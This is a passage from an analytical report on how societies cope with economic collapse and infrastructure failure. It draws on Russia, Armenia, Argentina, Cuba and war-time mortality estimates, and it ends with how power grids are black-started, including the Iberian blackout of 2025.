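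Companies also began trading without cash. Barter grew from about 5 per cent of Russian industrial sales in 1992 to about half in 1998. A power station might accept steel from a factory, pass it to a railway and receive coal deliveries in return. Some employers paid workers in saucepans or glassware, which the workers then tried to sell by the roadside. Barter kept many factories open, but managers needed telephones to arrange the swaps and trains to move the goods.

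Private businesses also needed somebody to make customers pay their debts, because the courts were slow and the police were weak. Former wrestlers and boxers, ex-convicts and veterans of the war in Afghanistan offered to do it. In *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002), the sociologist Vadim Volkov describes how their gangs began with extortion and later provided real services. They recovered debts, checked business partners and met each other to settle disputes, often for 20 to 30 per cent of a firm's profits. Russians called this protection a *krysha*, or roof.

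This is close to Olson's account of the bandit who settles down, since a gang that expected to collect from a business next month had a reason to keep it open. But the Russian gangs had competitors that Somali militias lacked. A 1992 law allowed private security companies, and many former police and KGB officers set them up and took customers from the gangs. The state still had loyal armed forces and pushed many of the gangs aside by about 2000. After a longer collapse, there might be no state left to do this.

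### Why so many Russians died

*Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005) reports that male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and that female life expectancy fell by 3.3 years. Between 1992 and 2001, when Russia was at peace except for the wars in Chechnya, some 2.5 to 3 million more Russians died in middle age than would have died at 1991 death rates. That is more than twice the death toll of the siege of Leningrad.

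Hunger killed few of them. The share of underweight adults hardly changed between 1993 and 2000, and fewer infants and children died than before. Death rates rose most among people of working age. The rate for men aged 35 to 44 went up by 74 per cent in five years, compared with 14 per cent for men aged 75 to 84. Hospitals got worse, but deaths in childbirth, which medical care can nearly always prevent, rose only from 49 per 100,000 births in 1989 to 53 in 1995.

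Brainerd and Cutler attribute 42 per cent of the increase in men's deaths between 1989 and 1994 to heart disease and strokes. About a third came from external causes, which include accidents, suicide, homicide and alcohol poisoning (7 per cent on its own). They estimate that heavier drinking explains about a quarter of the increase and stress explains another quarter, which leaves about half unexplained. By the end of 1994, alcohol had become 58 per cent cheaper relative to other goods.

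Drinking may have killed some of the people whose death certificates give heart disease as the cause. *Identifying potential differences in cause-of-death coding practices across Russian regions* describes two studies with conflicting results. In Barnaul, in Siberia, 14 per cent of men aged 35 to 69 whose deaths doctors had attributed to heart and circulatory disease had a potentially lethal amount of alcohol in their blood. In Izhevsk, near the Urals, researchers checked 309 men's deaths and found no alcohol deaths wrongly recorded as heart disease.

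Homicide also rose sharply, but it accounted for little of the rise in deaths. Russia registered about 21,000 homicides in 1990 and 48,000 in 1994, while deaths from all causes rose from about 1.66 million to 2.30 million. The extra homicides were about 4 per cent of the extra deaths. Officials also recorded many violent deaths without saying whether they were murders, so the true share was probably higher. If murders among those deaths rose by as much as registered homicides did, the share would be about 8 per cent. Most of the killings that police solved followed drunken quarrels between people who knew each other, although contract killings of bankers got far more attention.

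These figures don't transfer easily to a long infrastructure failure. Cheap vodka contributed to the deaths in Russia, and it might become scarce after such a failure. Poland and the Czech Republic also went through severe economic shocks in the early 1990s without a comparable rise in deaths. But Russia shows that deaths can rise even when people neither starve nor fight over food, so an estimate that counts only starvation and violence can miss most of them.

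### Armenia's winters without power

Of these cases, Armenia comes closest to a cold country with very little electricity. The Soviet authorities had closed its only nuclear power station, at Metsamor, after the earthquake of December 1988. During the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan cut off Armenia's main gas and railway links, and Turkey closed its border with Armenia in 1993. The remaining gas came through Georgia, where saboteurs repeatedly blew up the pipeline.

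In the winters from 1992 to 1995, many homes had electricity for only one or two hours a day, and heating in blocks of flats stopped. Families moved into one room, installed a small stove with a pipe through the window, and burned wood, kerosene, furniture and sometimes books. Residents of the capital, Yerevan, cut down many of the city's trees. Schools closed for the coldest weeks, most factories stood idle and the government rationed bread.

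Neighbours shared stoves and told each other when the power had come on. Some people also ran illegal cables from the lines that supplied hospitals or the metro, which gave them light but could overload the equipment. Most of them probably thought of this as common sense, and it wasn't predation, but it further weakened an already weak grid.

Life expectancy in Armenia fell by 1.6 years in the early 1990s, much less than in Russia. In neighbouring Azerbaijan, which had its own oil, it fell by 4.2 years. Brainerd and Cutler warn that death records in the Caucasus are less reliable than Russian ones, and the war also killed people in both countries. Even so, a death toll close to Leningrad's would be hard to miss. Armenians went through three winters with hardly any electricity, but there was no mass starvation or general breakdown of order.

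Armenian households had advantages that a global failure would remove. They received wheat and fuel as foreign aid, much of it from the United States, and Armenians abroad sent money. Hundreds of thousands of people left, many of them for Russia, which left fewer people to feed. The government had also disarmed the country's largest militia in 1990, before the worst shortages, and the war gave residents a common enemy. The worst of the crisis ended after engineers restarted one of the Metsamor reactors in late 1995 with Russian help.

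### Looting in Argentina

Argentina in 2001 had electricity and plenty of food, but many people had no money. The economy had been shrinking since 1998. On 1 December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks. The limit hurt people who worked for cash, because their customers could no longer pay them.

Crowds in Argentina began looting shops in mid-December 2001. Over about a week they looted nearly 300, roughly a fifth as many as were looted in New York during the 1977 blackout, even though Argentina had 37 million people. Police and shopkeepers killed about 20 people during the looting. On 19 December President Fernando de la Rúa declared a state of siege, and huge crowds protested by banging pots in the streets. The next day police shot protesters in the centre of Buenos Aires, and de la Rúa resigned. In all, about 39 people died in the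 unrest.

The sociologist Javier Auyero spent years investigating how the looting started. In Moreno, a poor district west of the capital, leaflets had invited people to loot named supermarkets at set times. *Routine Politics and Violence in Argentina* (2007), his book, describes how local brokers for the Peronist party, which opposed de la Rúa, told residents where the looting would take place. Some residents went because they had heard a shop would be giving away food.

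Auyero and Timothy Moran also analysed press reports of 289 episodes of looting. They found that police tended to protect the big supermarket chains, while brokers appeared more often where crowds attacked small local shops. These counts are rough, because reporters could easily have missed a broker who stayed in the background or mistaken a neighbour for one. The interviews are stronger evidence because looters and shopkeepers described the same arrangements.

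People joined the looting because they needed food, and some crowds probably formed without an organiser. But hunger had been spreading for years, while the looting lasted about a week and stopped soon after the president fell. An estimate that predicts looting from hunger alone would get the timing wrong. In ordinary times the same brokers handed out food and medicine to their supporters, so a network that helps people survive can also be used to organise looting.

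### Barter clubs and soup kitchens

Argentines had also been building a substitute for money. In May 1995, about 20 people in Bernal, south of Buenos Aires, started a barter club. A member might bring pizzas, sell them for paper notes called *créditos* and spend the notes on a haircut. Similar clubs spread across the country and had several hundred thousand members by 2000. By mid-2002, organisers claimed about 2.5 million members in some 5,000 clubs. Nobody kept a reliable register, and some people belonged to more than one club.

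Most of the clubs closed within about a year of that peak. Organisers had printed too many notes and criminals forged more, so prices in créditos soared. Newcomers brought old clothes and wanted food, but the members who baked had to buy flour with pesos they no longer had. In the spring of 2002 the government also began paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of households. The scheme eventually reached about two million people, and many of them no longer needed the clubs.

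The barter clubs' failure fits Olson's point about large groups. Twenty members meeting in a garage could see who was printing notes and who never brought anything to sell, but 2.5 million could not. Barter clubs might still help a small town after an infrastructure failure if some members had food to sell. The clubs could not have fed Argentina's cities without the farms, mills and lorries of the ordinary economy.

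Neighbourhood assemblies grew quickly too. A research centre counted about 270 of them in March 2002, mostly in and around Buenos Aires. Residents met on street corners to argue about politics, and many assemblies also bought food in bulk or opened soup kitchens. Most faded within a year or two, as members quarrelled with activists from left-wing parties and the economy recovered. Churches and organisations of unemployed workers ran many more kitchens, often with food that the government supplied.

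Argentina harvested nearly 70 million tonnes of grain and oilseeds that season, almost two tonnes for each resident, and exported most of it. Yet in late 2002 doctors in Tucumán, a poor northern province, reported that children were dying of malnutrition. Volunteers had kept many people fed but had not reached everyone.

### Cuba's blackouts since 2024

Cuba's whole grid collapsed in October 2024, and engineers took about four days to restore it. It has collapsed many times since, and the failure of 18 September 2026 was the eighth national blackout of the year, according to El Diario NY's *Cuba sufre su octavo apagón nacional en el año* (2026). Three of them happened within eight days in July. Between these collapses, some areas have lost power for more than 20 hours a day, and occasionally for several days at a time.

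Cuba's power stations are old and short of fuel. The country needs a little over 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40,000, and the United States has blocked oil shipments since January. On 25 October a line failure cut off the provinces of Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo while the country was already short of more than 1,700 megawatts, as The Rio Times reported in *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026). That shortfall is roughly half of Cuba's normal peak demand.

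People have protested more than they have looted. During the July blackouts, Cubans in several towns banged pots and burned piles of rubbish, according to BBC reporting relayed in NTN24's *Las protestas estallan en Cuba ante el tercer apagón eléctrico nacional* (2026). President Miguel Díaz-Canel told them to direct their anger at the United States. Some people who owned generators had no fuel to run them.

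In November, residents of Calabazar, on the edge of Havana, reportedly set fire to a bridge after more than a week without power, and the electricity came back soon afterwards. *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage* (Salinas, 2026) relies on videos from social media, so the details are uncertain. If the account is right, the protest worked because there was still electricity to supply. After a complete failure, burning a bridge would not restore power and might block food deliveries.

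Crime is much harder to judge because the government publishes few figures. Independent groups that collect press and social media reports have counted more thefts and robberies in recent years, but some of the increase may come from more people posting about them. Neighbours charge each other's phones from a generator or solar panel, cook together over charcoal and share meat before it spoils, but nobody has measured how common this is either.

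Fear of punishment also keeps the streets quiet. Courts gave long prison sentences to people who joined the protests of July 2021, and the authorities sent Interior Ministry forces to Calabazar. Where there is no looting, the reason could be generosity among neighbours, fear or both, and it is hard to tell which because Cuba lacks reliable surveys. More than a million people have left the country since 2021, many of them young adults.

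### What these societies still had

| Place | Electricity | Food from elsewhere | Help from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1990s | About three-quarters of 1990 output at the lowest point | Large farms and imports | Pensions, though often late, and very cheap housing |
| Armenia, 1992–95 | One or two hours a day in many homes | Imported wheat and foreign aid | Bread rations |
| Argentina, 2001–02 | Nearly normal | A harvest far larger than the country needed | Payments to about two million people |
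| Cuba, since 2024 | Less than four hours a day in some areas | Imports and parcels from relatives | Shrinking food rations |

Housing helped Russian households survive. Most Russians lived in flats that the state had built, and they could take ownership of them for almost nothing. Landlords and banks rarely evicted anyone for missing payments, and district heating mostly kept working. A family could therefore lose all its wages and still have a heated home with running water. In an infrastructure failure, the family would keep its home but lose the heat and water.

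Russia also had enough grain. Its 1998 harvest of about 48 million tonnes was the worst in decades, but still came to about 325 kilograms per person. About 215 kilograms of grain would provide one person with 2,000 kilocalories a day for a year. Farmers fed much of the crop to animals, so people could have eaten less meat before anyone had to go without bread.

Police forces also continued to operate in all four countries. The Argentine and Cuban police were sometimes brutal, and Russian officers took bribes, but a gang that seized a warehouse could still expect the police to retake it.

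These cases are good evidence that people can go for years without their wages, their savings or most of their electricity and not start preying on each other. It is therefore hard to defend an assumption that violence begins as soon as the power fails or the banks close. Armenia is the strongest evidence, because its people had the least electricity and the coldest homes.

These four cases are weak evidence about what people do once food stops arriving, because it kept arriving in all four countries. They could reasonably inform estimates of deaths in a regional failure that outsiders can relieve, or in the weeks when a government still has food to distribute. Leningrad and the Russian civil war are closer precedents for the months after food stocks run out, and a much larger share of the population died in both.

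## What share of deaths does violence cause?

Deliberate injury caused few of the deaths after Hurricane Katrina, and homicides were a small part of Russia's extra deaths in the 1990s. In wars and in famines that governments helped to cause, violence's share of deaths has ranged from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths. The share varies partly because the crises differed and partly because researchers count deaths in different ways.

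### How researchers estimate excess deaths

Few countries register deaths reliably during a war, so researchers usually interview a sample of households. An adult in each household lists everyone who lived there on a date before the crisis and says who has died since, when and from what cause. The researchers calculate a death rate, subtract a baseline (the rate they would expect without the crisis) and scale the difference up to the whole population.

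Suppose that 10 million people live in a region where 0.5 in every 10,000 would normally die each day, and a survey finds that the rate has risen to 1.5. The region then has 1,000 excess deaths a day, or 365,000 in a year. If 20 per cent of these excess deaths are violent, violence killed 73,000 people, and hunger, disease or lack of care killed 292,000.

The researchers measured the death rate of 1.5, but a baseline such as the 0.5 usually has to come from older or less reliable data. If the true baseline was 0.7, there were only 292,000 excess deaths, and the same 73,000 killings make up 25 per cent of them. An error in the baseline therefore changes the violent share even if the researchers counted every killing correctly.

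Interviews can also miss deaths or count them twice. Nobody is left to report a family in which everyone died, and parents may not mention a baby who lived for a few days. Two brothers in different households might both report their father's death.

The share also depends on whether it is calculated from all deaths or only from excess deaths. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* reports that families attributed 19 per cent of deaths in their households since 2001 to war violence. The national estimate for 2003–2011 was about 240,000 violent deaths out of 405,000 excess deaths, or 59 per cent. The first percentage is lower mainly because it is a share of all deaths, including those of people who would have died anyway.

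### Estimates from seven crises

The largest death toll in any recent war comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, carried out five surveys. Its *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo* puts excess deaths at 5.4 million between August 1998 and April 2007. In the first four surveys, violence caused less than 10 per cent of deaths, according to ENN's *Mortality in the DRC*. Most deaths were from malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia, malnutrition and other conditions that are easy to prevent or treat.

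Violence probably also caused a small share of deaths in Somalia's famine of 1991–92, but nobody counted killings across the country. The Refugee Policy Group, an American research organisation, estimated in 1994 that about 200,000 to 240,000 people had died in the famine. Human rights investigators thought fighting in Mogadishu alone had killed about 14,000 between November 1991 and February 1992. Those killings would be 5 to 7 per cent of the combined total, but this figure leaves out violent deaths in many other places.

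Degomme and Guha-Sapir (2010), in *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur conflict*, estimated 298,271 excess deaths in the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, up to the end of 2008. African Arguments' *Darfur* reports that they estimated 62,305 of these deaths, or 21 per cent, were violent. Using a higher baseline death rate, more typical of sub-Saharan Africa, reduced their total to 210,607, which would raise the violent share to 30 per cent.

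Both percentages may be too low. *Mortality in South Sudan and Darfur* (2014) accepts the study's evidence on hunger and disease but calls its figure for violent deaths in the first months of the war preposterous, because that figure came from a discredited American government document. The study's own estimates begin in September 2003, after some of the early massacres.

In *Estimates of crisis-attributable mortality in South Sudan, December 2013-April 2018*, Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2018) estimated 382,900 excess deaths and about 190,000 people killed, which suggests that violence caused about half of the excess deaths. Surveys covered only some counties and months, so they used 210 of them to work out how death rates varied with fighting, displacement, food aid and other conditions, and then estimated the rates everywhere else. The true share may be lower, because the figure for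 killings includes some that would have happened without the war, and because respondents seem to have left out many young children, who are more likely to die of disease.

In Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, researchers could not safely go from door to door after war broke out in April 2023. *War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated deaths by comparing three lists of the dead, two from online surveys and one from social media. If two independent lists each hold 100 names and share ten, each list probably includes about a tenth of the dead, so about 1,000 people died. The actual calculation was more complicated, because a death that appears on one list may be more likely to appear on another.

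Dahab and colleagues estimated that 61,202 people died in Khartoum State in almost 14 months, 26,024 of them from intentional injuries. About 95 per cent of the deaths were on none of the lists of deaths they compared, so the estimate depends heavily on their statistical model. Varying how strictly they matched names between lists, within a plausible range, gave estimates of violent deaths from about 7,000 to 26,000.

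Violence caused 42.5 per cent of all deaths in Khartoum, but its share of excess deaths is unclear. The estimated death rate was 9.7 per 1,000 people a year, compared with 6.5 for Sudan as a whole before the war. Subtracting that baseline leaves only about 20,000 excess deaths, fewer than the number of violent deaths. This would mean that deaths from all other causes fell during the war, which is hard to believe. Khartoum was healthier than the rest of Sudan, so its true baseline was probably lower. The lists also contained implausibly few children. Dahab told Radio Dabanga's *Sudan researcher* that the main difficulty was knowing how many people had lived in Khartoum and how many remained.

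The highest share comes from Gaza, where war began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households around the end of 2024 (*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, 2026). They estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 8,540 excess deaths from other causes, a violent share of 90 per cent. Gaza's Ministry of Health had counted about 49,090 violent deaths by then.

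The Israeli demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin argue that the survey may have counted some deaths twice, according to Eyal's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (2026). They also criticise the sampling, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Gaza Mortality Survey flawed, may have inflated numbers, former professor claims*. One interview team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths in the main sample, partly because it visited shelters that gave priority to families with casualties. Without that team's interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100.

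Spagat and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by asking only about people who lived together before the war. The households they recorded were slightly smaller than average, which is some evidence that respondents did not add other relatives. The criticism matters a good deal for the total but has little effect on the share due to violence, which would be 85 per cent even with the ministry's lower count of violent deaths.

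China's famine of 1959–61 was at the other extreme in size, with most estimates between 15 and 45 million deaths. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter attributes 6 to 8 per cent of the deaths to beatings, torture and summary killings.

| Crisis | Total | Violent share | Method | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1998–2007 | 5.4 million | Under 10% of all deaths up to 2004 | Five surveys by the International Rescue Committee | Other researchers' estimates start at about 200,000 |
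| Darfur, 2003–08 | 298,000 | 21% | Degomme and Guha-Sapir combined 63 surveys | 178,000–462,000 |
| Somalia, 1991–92 | 200,000–240,000 famine deaths | At least 5–7%, counting only killings in Mogadishu | Researchers pieced together local data | 200,000–240,000 |
| South Sudan, 2013–18 | 383,000 | About 50% | Checchi and colleagues modelled death rates from 210 surveys | 184,000–581,000, depending on population figures |
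| Khartoum, 2023–24 | 61,000 deaths from all causes | 42.5% of all deaths | Dahab and colleagues compared three lists | 22,000–209,000 |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 83,700 | 90% | Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households | About 68,000–99,000, adding the limits for each kind of death |
| China, 1959–61 | 15–45 million | 6–8%, disputed | Historians and demographers used census data and party archives | 15–45 million |

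### Why the share varies so much

The type of fighting explains part of the difference. In Gaza, a modern army bombarded a small, crowded territory that few people could leave. In Congo, armed groups robbed villages and drove people from their homes across a very large area with few clinics. The Kosovo war of 1998–99 also had a low ratio of indirect to violent deaths. Spagat and colleagues cite a count in which 281 of 13,517 deaths were indirect.

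The violent share also depends heavily on people's health before the crisis. In Gaza, deaths from disease and other non-violent causes roughly doubled, but the population was young and fairly healthy, so the increase was only 8,540. If Gaza had started with the baseline death rate that the International Rescue Committee used for Congo, doubling its non-violent deaths would have added about 50,000. With the same number of killings, the violent share would then have been about 60 per cent.

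Aid can prevent many of the indirect deaths. In Darfur, the number of aid workers fell by 18 per cent between mid-2006 and mid-2007, while the number of people affected rose from 3.5 to 4.2 million, according to ENN's *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur*. Death rates rose during that year. The loss of aid workers may have caused this increase, although insecurity could have both driven out aid workers and raised death rates in other ways.

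Violence's share of deaths also falls with time. *Violence and mortality in West Darfur, Sudan (2003-04)* reports that violence caused 68 to 93 per cent of deaths among displaced people before they reached the camps. A World Health Organization survey in September 2004, described by ReliefWeb, attributed only 12 per cent of displaced people's deaths in West Darfur, and 21 per cent in North Darfur, to injury or violence. The camps protected people from attack, but they were crowded and had poor sanitation, and diarrhoea spread. In Congo, 2.1 million of the estimated 5.4 million excess deaths came after the war formally ended in 2002.

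A survey can therefore report almost any share, depending on which months it covers. Refugees who have just escaped a massacre will mostly describe killings, while people who have spent three years in a camp will mostly describe illness. *Indirect Conflict Deaths*, a chapter of the 2008 report *Global Burden of Armed Violence*, says that disease and malnutrition had been the main causes of civilian deaths in most major conflicts since the late 1980s. The report suggests four indirect deaths for every violent one as a reasonable average, which is the source of the 20 per cent in the example. The table gives little reason to expect a new crisis to match that average.

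### The dispute over Congo's baseline

The figure of 5.4 million deaths in Congo depends on a baseline of about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people a month, the average for sub-Saharan Africa. In 2010 the Human Security Report Project, a research group in Canada, argued in *The Shrinking Costs of War* that this was far too low for Congo. The country had been poor and badly governed for decades before the war, and death rates in its western provinces, where there was little fighting, were also above 1.5. The group preferred a baseline of 2.0.

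This small change in the baseline greatly reduces the estimate of excess deaths. For January 2003 to April 2004, the International Rescue Committee estimated a national death rate of 2.1, which is 0.6 above its baseline and gives about 600,000 excess deaths. With a baseline of 2.0, the difference falls to 0.1 and the excess to about 100,000. The Human Security Report Project calculated that its own baseline would reduce the toll for the period covered by the last three surveys from 2.8 million to about 900,000.

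The group also objected that the first two surveys covered only a few areas of eastern Congo that were not a random sample, so their results might not apply to the rest of the east. It added that a separate national health survey in 2007 had found much lower death rates among young children than the committee had. Two Belgian demographers, André Lambert and Louis Lohlé-Tart, had already used voter registration to estimate only about 200,000 excess deaths between 1998 and 2004.

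The committee and its researchers defended the baseline as cautious because published estimates of Congo's death rate before the war were lower than 1.5. They also argued that death rates in the west were a poor guide to peacetime rates, since the war had damaged trade and health services there too. Their surveys had consistently found higher death rates in the east, where most of the fighting was, and those rates fell after the war ended.

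As critics argue, the early surveys probably could not support a precise national total. But the higher death rates in the east are good evidence that the war killed many people through disease, even if the baseline death rate was wrong. Congo had not held a census since 1984, so nobody can say with confidence whether the number of excess deaths was closer to one million or five million.

The violent share is just as uncertain. If 300,000 people died by violence, for example, that would be under 6 per cent of 5.4 million excess deaths but 30 per cent of one million. Congo is the usual example of a war in which violence directly caused few of the deaths, but that view depends partly on a baseline death rate that nobody measured well.

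### How many people did officials beat to death in China?

During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China quickly, the government put villagers into communes and collected grain based on wildly exaggerated harvest figures. Local officials beat people for stealing food, hiding grain or failing to work. Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million people died from such violence, out of at least 45 million deaths.

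His estimate relies on Communist Party archives, including reports by investigators the party sent to some of the worst areas. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province, about a million people died, and investigators recorded that officials and militiamen had beaten some 67,000 of them to death. That is nearly 7 per cent, close to the middle of Dikötter's national range.

The party wrote the reports for its own use, which is good reason to think that killings like those in Xinyang happened. It is less clear whether the percentage applies to the whole country. It may be too high, because Xinyang was notorious even within the party, and investigators had a political reason to blame the famine on cruel local officials instead of on Mao's policies. But officials elsewhere could hide beatings more easily if no investigators came, and a hungry person who died a week after a beating might have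 been recorded as dying of illness.

Suppose that places that accounted for a quarter of the deaths were as violent as Xinyang and the rest were a tenth as violent. Beatings would then account for about 2 per cent of deaths, or roughly a million people if 45 million died. The calculation is hypothetical, but it shows that the evidence from Xinyang could be accurate and the national figure still too high by more than half.

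The total is also disputed, again partly because of the baseline. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda criticised Dikötter for assuming an implausibly low normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 people a year, which makes the famine's toll look larger. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million deaths, while some demographers estimate half that or less. On any of these totals, hunger and the diseases that come with it caused most of the deaths.

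### Deaths by violence and deaths because of violence

In Xinyang, militiamen guarded the roads to stop people leaving, officials punished anyone who took grain from the store, and some canteens refused food to people who were too weak to work. Many of the villagers who starved would have lived if they could have eaten the stored grain or walked to another province. They died because of violence or the threat of it, even if nobody had hit them, but a count of causes would list them under hunger.

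The same is true of many deaths in Somalia, where armed men had emptied the farmers' grain stores. In Congo, the International Rescue Committee's researchers estimated that mortality would fall almost to normal without the effects of violence, even though few people died from injuries. Checchi and colleagues concluded that violence was probably the main cause of indirect deaths in South Sudan. In their model, death rates were higher where there was more fighting and where people had attacked aid workers, and lower where agencies had handed out food. Models like these can't prove that violence caused the deaths, because fighting may be worse in places that were already poor. But it is well documented that violence can cause deaths through robbery, flight and blocked aid.

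To count the deaths that happened because of violence, a researcher has to compare the actual death toll with what it would have been if nobody had used force. In the example with 365,000 excess deaths, 73,000 people, or 20 per cent, died by violence. If half of the other 292,000 would have survived had gunmen let the food convoys through, violence was responsible for another 146,000 deaths, and its full share was 60 per cent. Surveys rarely measure this larger share because respondents can usually say that a child died of diarrhoea, but not whether the child would have lived if the road had been open.

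Most excess deaths in a war can often reasonably be attributed to the fighting. But after an infrastructure failure, many people would die even if everyone cooperated, so only the deaths beyond those could be attributed to violence. The indirect deaths in Congo or Darfur therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would die because of violence after a blackout.

The share of deaths caused by violence doesn't transfer well either, because it falls whenever more people die of other causes. The rate of killing is easier to compare. In South Sudan, violence killed about 4.4 people per 1,000 each year. At that rate, a region of 10 million people would have 44,000 violent deaths in a year. Those 44,000 deaths would be 10 per cent of the total if hunger and disease killed another 400,000 people, but about 1 per cent if they killed 4 million.

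## Can local cooperation restart power grids and supply chains?

Neighbours can prevent some deaths from hunger and disease after an infrastructure failure, but restarting a grid requires people who do not know one another to work together across many organisations.

### What neighbours can do

In earlier cases, neighbours pulled people out of rubble, shared water from a borehole and guarded their streets. Local cooperation can also feed a lot of people. After Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in October 2012, activists from the Occupy Wall Street protests set up kitchens and supply depots in churches, an effort they called Occupy Sandy. About 60,000 people volunteered, according to a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. They cleared flooded homes and carried food and medicine up dark stairwells to people who could not get down.

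Occupy Sandy listed the supplies it needed on an Amazon wedding registry, and donors around the country paid for them. The registry depended on banks, warehouses and delivery lorries that the storm had not affected. Electricity companies, not the volunteers, repaired the grid, with thousands of workers from other states.

Sudan is a harder test, because much of the state stopped working when war broke out in April 2023. Volunteers formed Emergency Response Rooms, many of which grew out of neighbourhood committees that had organised protests against the country's rulers. They run kitchens, provide basic health care, evacuate civilians and repair water systems, according to Devex's *Sudan’s emergency groups are the future of humanitarian aid, not a stopgap*. By 2025 there were about 26,000 volunteers in some 700 rooms. Armed men have killed dozens of volunteers and detained others, often because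 each side suspects them of helping the other.

The volunteers have struggled to find money. They buy much of their food with donations from Sudanese people abroad and from aid agencies. In 2025 the Sudan Humanitarian Fund allocated $25 million to mutual aid groups, including the rooms, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. That was about 76 cents for each of the more than 33 million people who needed help.

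When the United States froze its foreign aid early in 2025, more than 1,100 community kitchens in Sudan closed within weeks. Other agencies gave money but could not replace the American funding, according to the BBC's *Sudan's life-saving community kitchens on verge of collapse*. ReliefWeb describes a woman named Hanan who turned to a community kitchen after her food aid stopped, but that kitchen then closed too.

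Middle East Eye reported that by April 2026 almost half of Sudan's community kitchens had closed in six months. TRT World's *Three years on, Sudan’s community kitchens are collapsing under war and hunger* reports that closures were most common in "relatively stable" areas such as Port Sudan, where donors had not kept up with the need, while kitchens in areas of active fighting stayed open. This is strong evidence that people will keep cooperating in great danger, but it also shows that they can do little without supplies. In the besieged city of el-Fasher, the kitchens were serving animal fodder by the time the city fell in October 2025.

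The kitchens also need working infrastructure. Many receive donations through a banking app, and when Sudan's phone networks went down in February 2024, kitchens in Khartoum closed because they could not get their money. YES! Magazine's *The Communal Kitchens Fighting Famine in Sudan* reports that some rooms had cut back to one meal a week. Volunteers cited power and communications blackouts, as well as security threats and a lack of funds.

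### How engineers restart a dead grid

A black start means restarting a power grid from complete shutdown without outside power. This is difficult because most large power stations cannot start without electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems, and they normally draw that electricity from the grid.

Engineers therefore begin with a plant that can start without power from the grid, usually a hydroelectric dam. Its operators need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open the gates and start the turbine. Some gas turbines can also start this way.

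Next, engineers connect the plant to a dead transmission line and extend the live section one substation at a time. They can't switch on the whole network at once because a long line with no customers on it tends to raise the voltage. They usually try to reach a larger power station early, to power the pumps it needs to start.

Engineers then add customers in small blocks. On a European grid, the current alternates 50 times a second, and this frequency falls if customers take more power than the generators supply. Suppose a dam is supplying 20 megawatts and engineers connect a district that they expect to use 5 megawatts. After hours without power, the district's fridges and heaters all start together and use 12 megawatts. The turbine slows, the frequency drops, and protective equipment may disconnect the dam, in which case the engineers have to start again.

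Each live area is called an island. Before engineers join two islands, they match the islands' voltage and frequency and wait until the two voltages rise and fall together. Connecting them at the wrong moment can damage generators. Once the islands are joined, they can support each other, and engineers can safely add larger blocks of customers.

| Step | Fuel and power | Telecoms and control rooms | Staff |
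|---|---|---|---|
| Start a plant | Water behind a dam, or gas or diesel, and charged batteries | Contact with the grid's control room | Plant operators, and mechanics if it fails to start |
| Energise lines | Batteries to work the switches in substations | Remote control of switches, or phone contact with crews | Grid controllers, and crews who can reach the substations |
| Add blocks of customers | More fuel as demand grows | Contact between power stations, the grid operator and local electricity companies | Controllers at each company |
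| Join islands | Enough fuel to keep both islands steady | Measurements from both sides of the switch | Engineers who can adjust the generators in each island |

Neighbours can't restart a power grid by pooling their solar panels. Most rooftop systems shut down when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute anyone repairing the lines. If the equipment was installed beforehand, a clinic can keep its lights on with a battery and a switch that disconnects it from the grid, and a village beside a small dam may be able to run its own grid.

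### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, and found that the blackout resulted from a combination of poor voltage control, power swings and generators that disconnected too easily (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*).

The voltage on Spain's grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more disconnected. About half a minute after the first large loss of generation, the whole peninsula was without power. The Spanish government's investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack in the roughly 133 gigabytes of computer security data they collected.

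Spain combined a black start with power from its neighbours. Within about ten minutes, France was sending power across the border to the Hernani substation in the Basque Country. At 13:07 engineers connected the first customers, who used 31 megawatts. Morocco sent power to the south, but that supply cut out unexpectedly and engineers had to restart the southern island, a section of the grid running separately from the rest. Dams that could start without outside power supplied other islands in the north.

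By 14:46 all of Spain's nuclear plants had outside power for their essential equipment. Engineers joined the main electrical islands between 17:49 and 19:53. The grid was meeting about half of demand by late evening, and 99.95 per cent by seven the next morning. Portugal restarted from two of its own power stations and began receiving power from Spain at 18:36.

Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The Spanish figure is consistent with a statement by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), that all its substations were live by four in the morning, though some customers waited longer for power.

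Despite these good results, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some power stations that were supposed to start without outside power failed to do so, and that several local electricity companies had trouble communicating with large grid users. European rules require grid operators to have at least 24 hours of backup power for their voice links. Spain completed the restart within that time, but if it had taken three days, engineers might have had to coordinate it without working phones.

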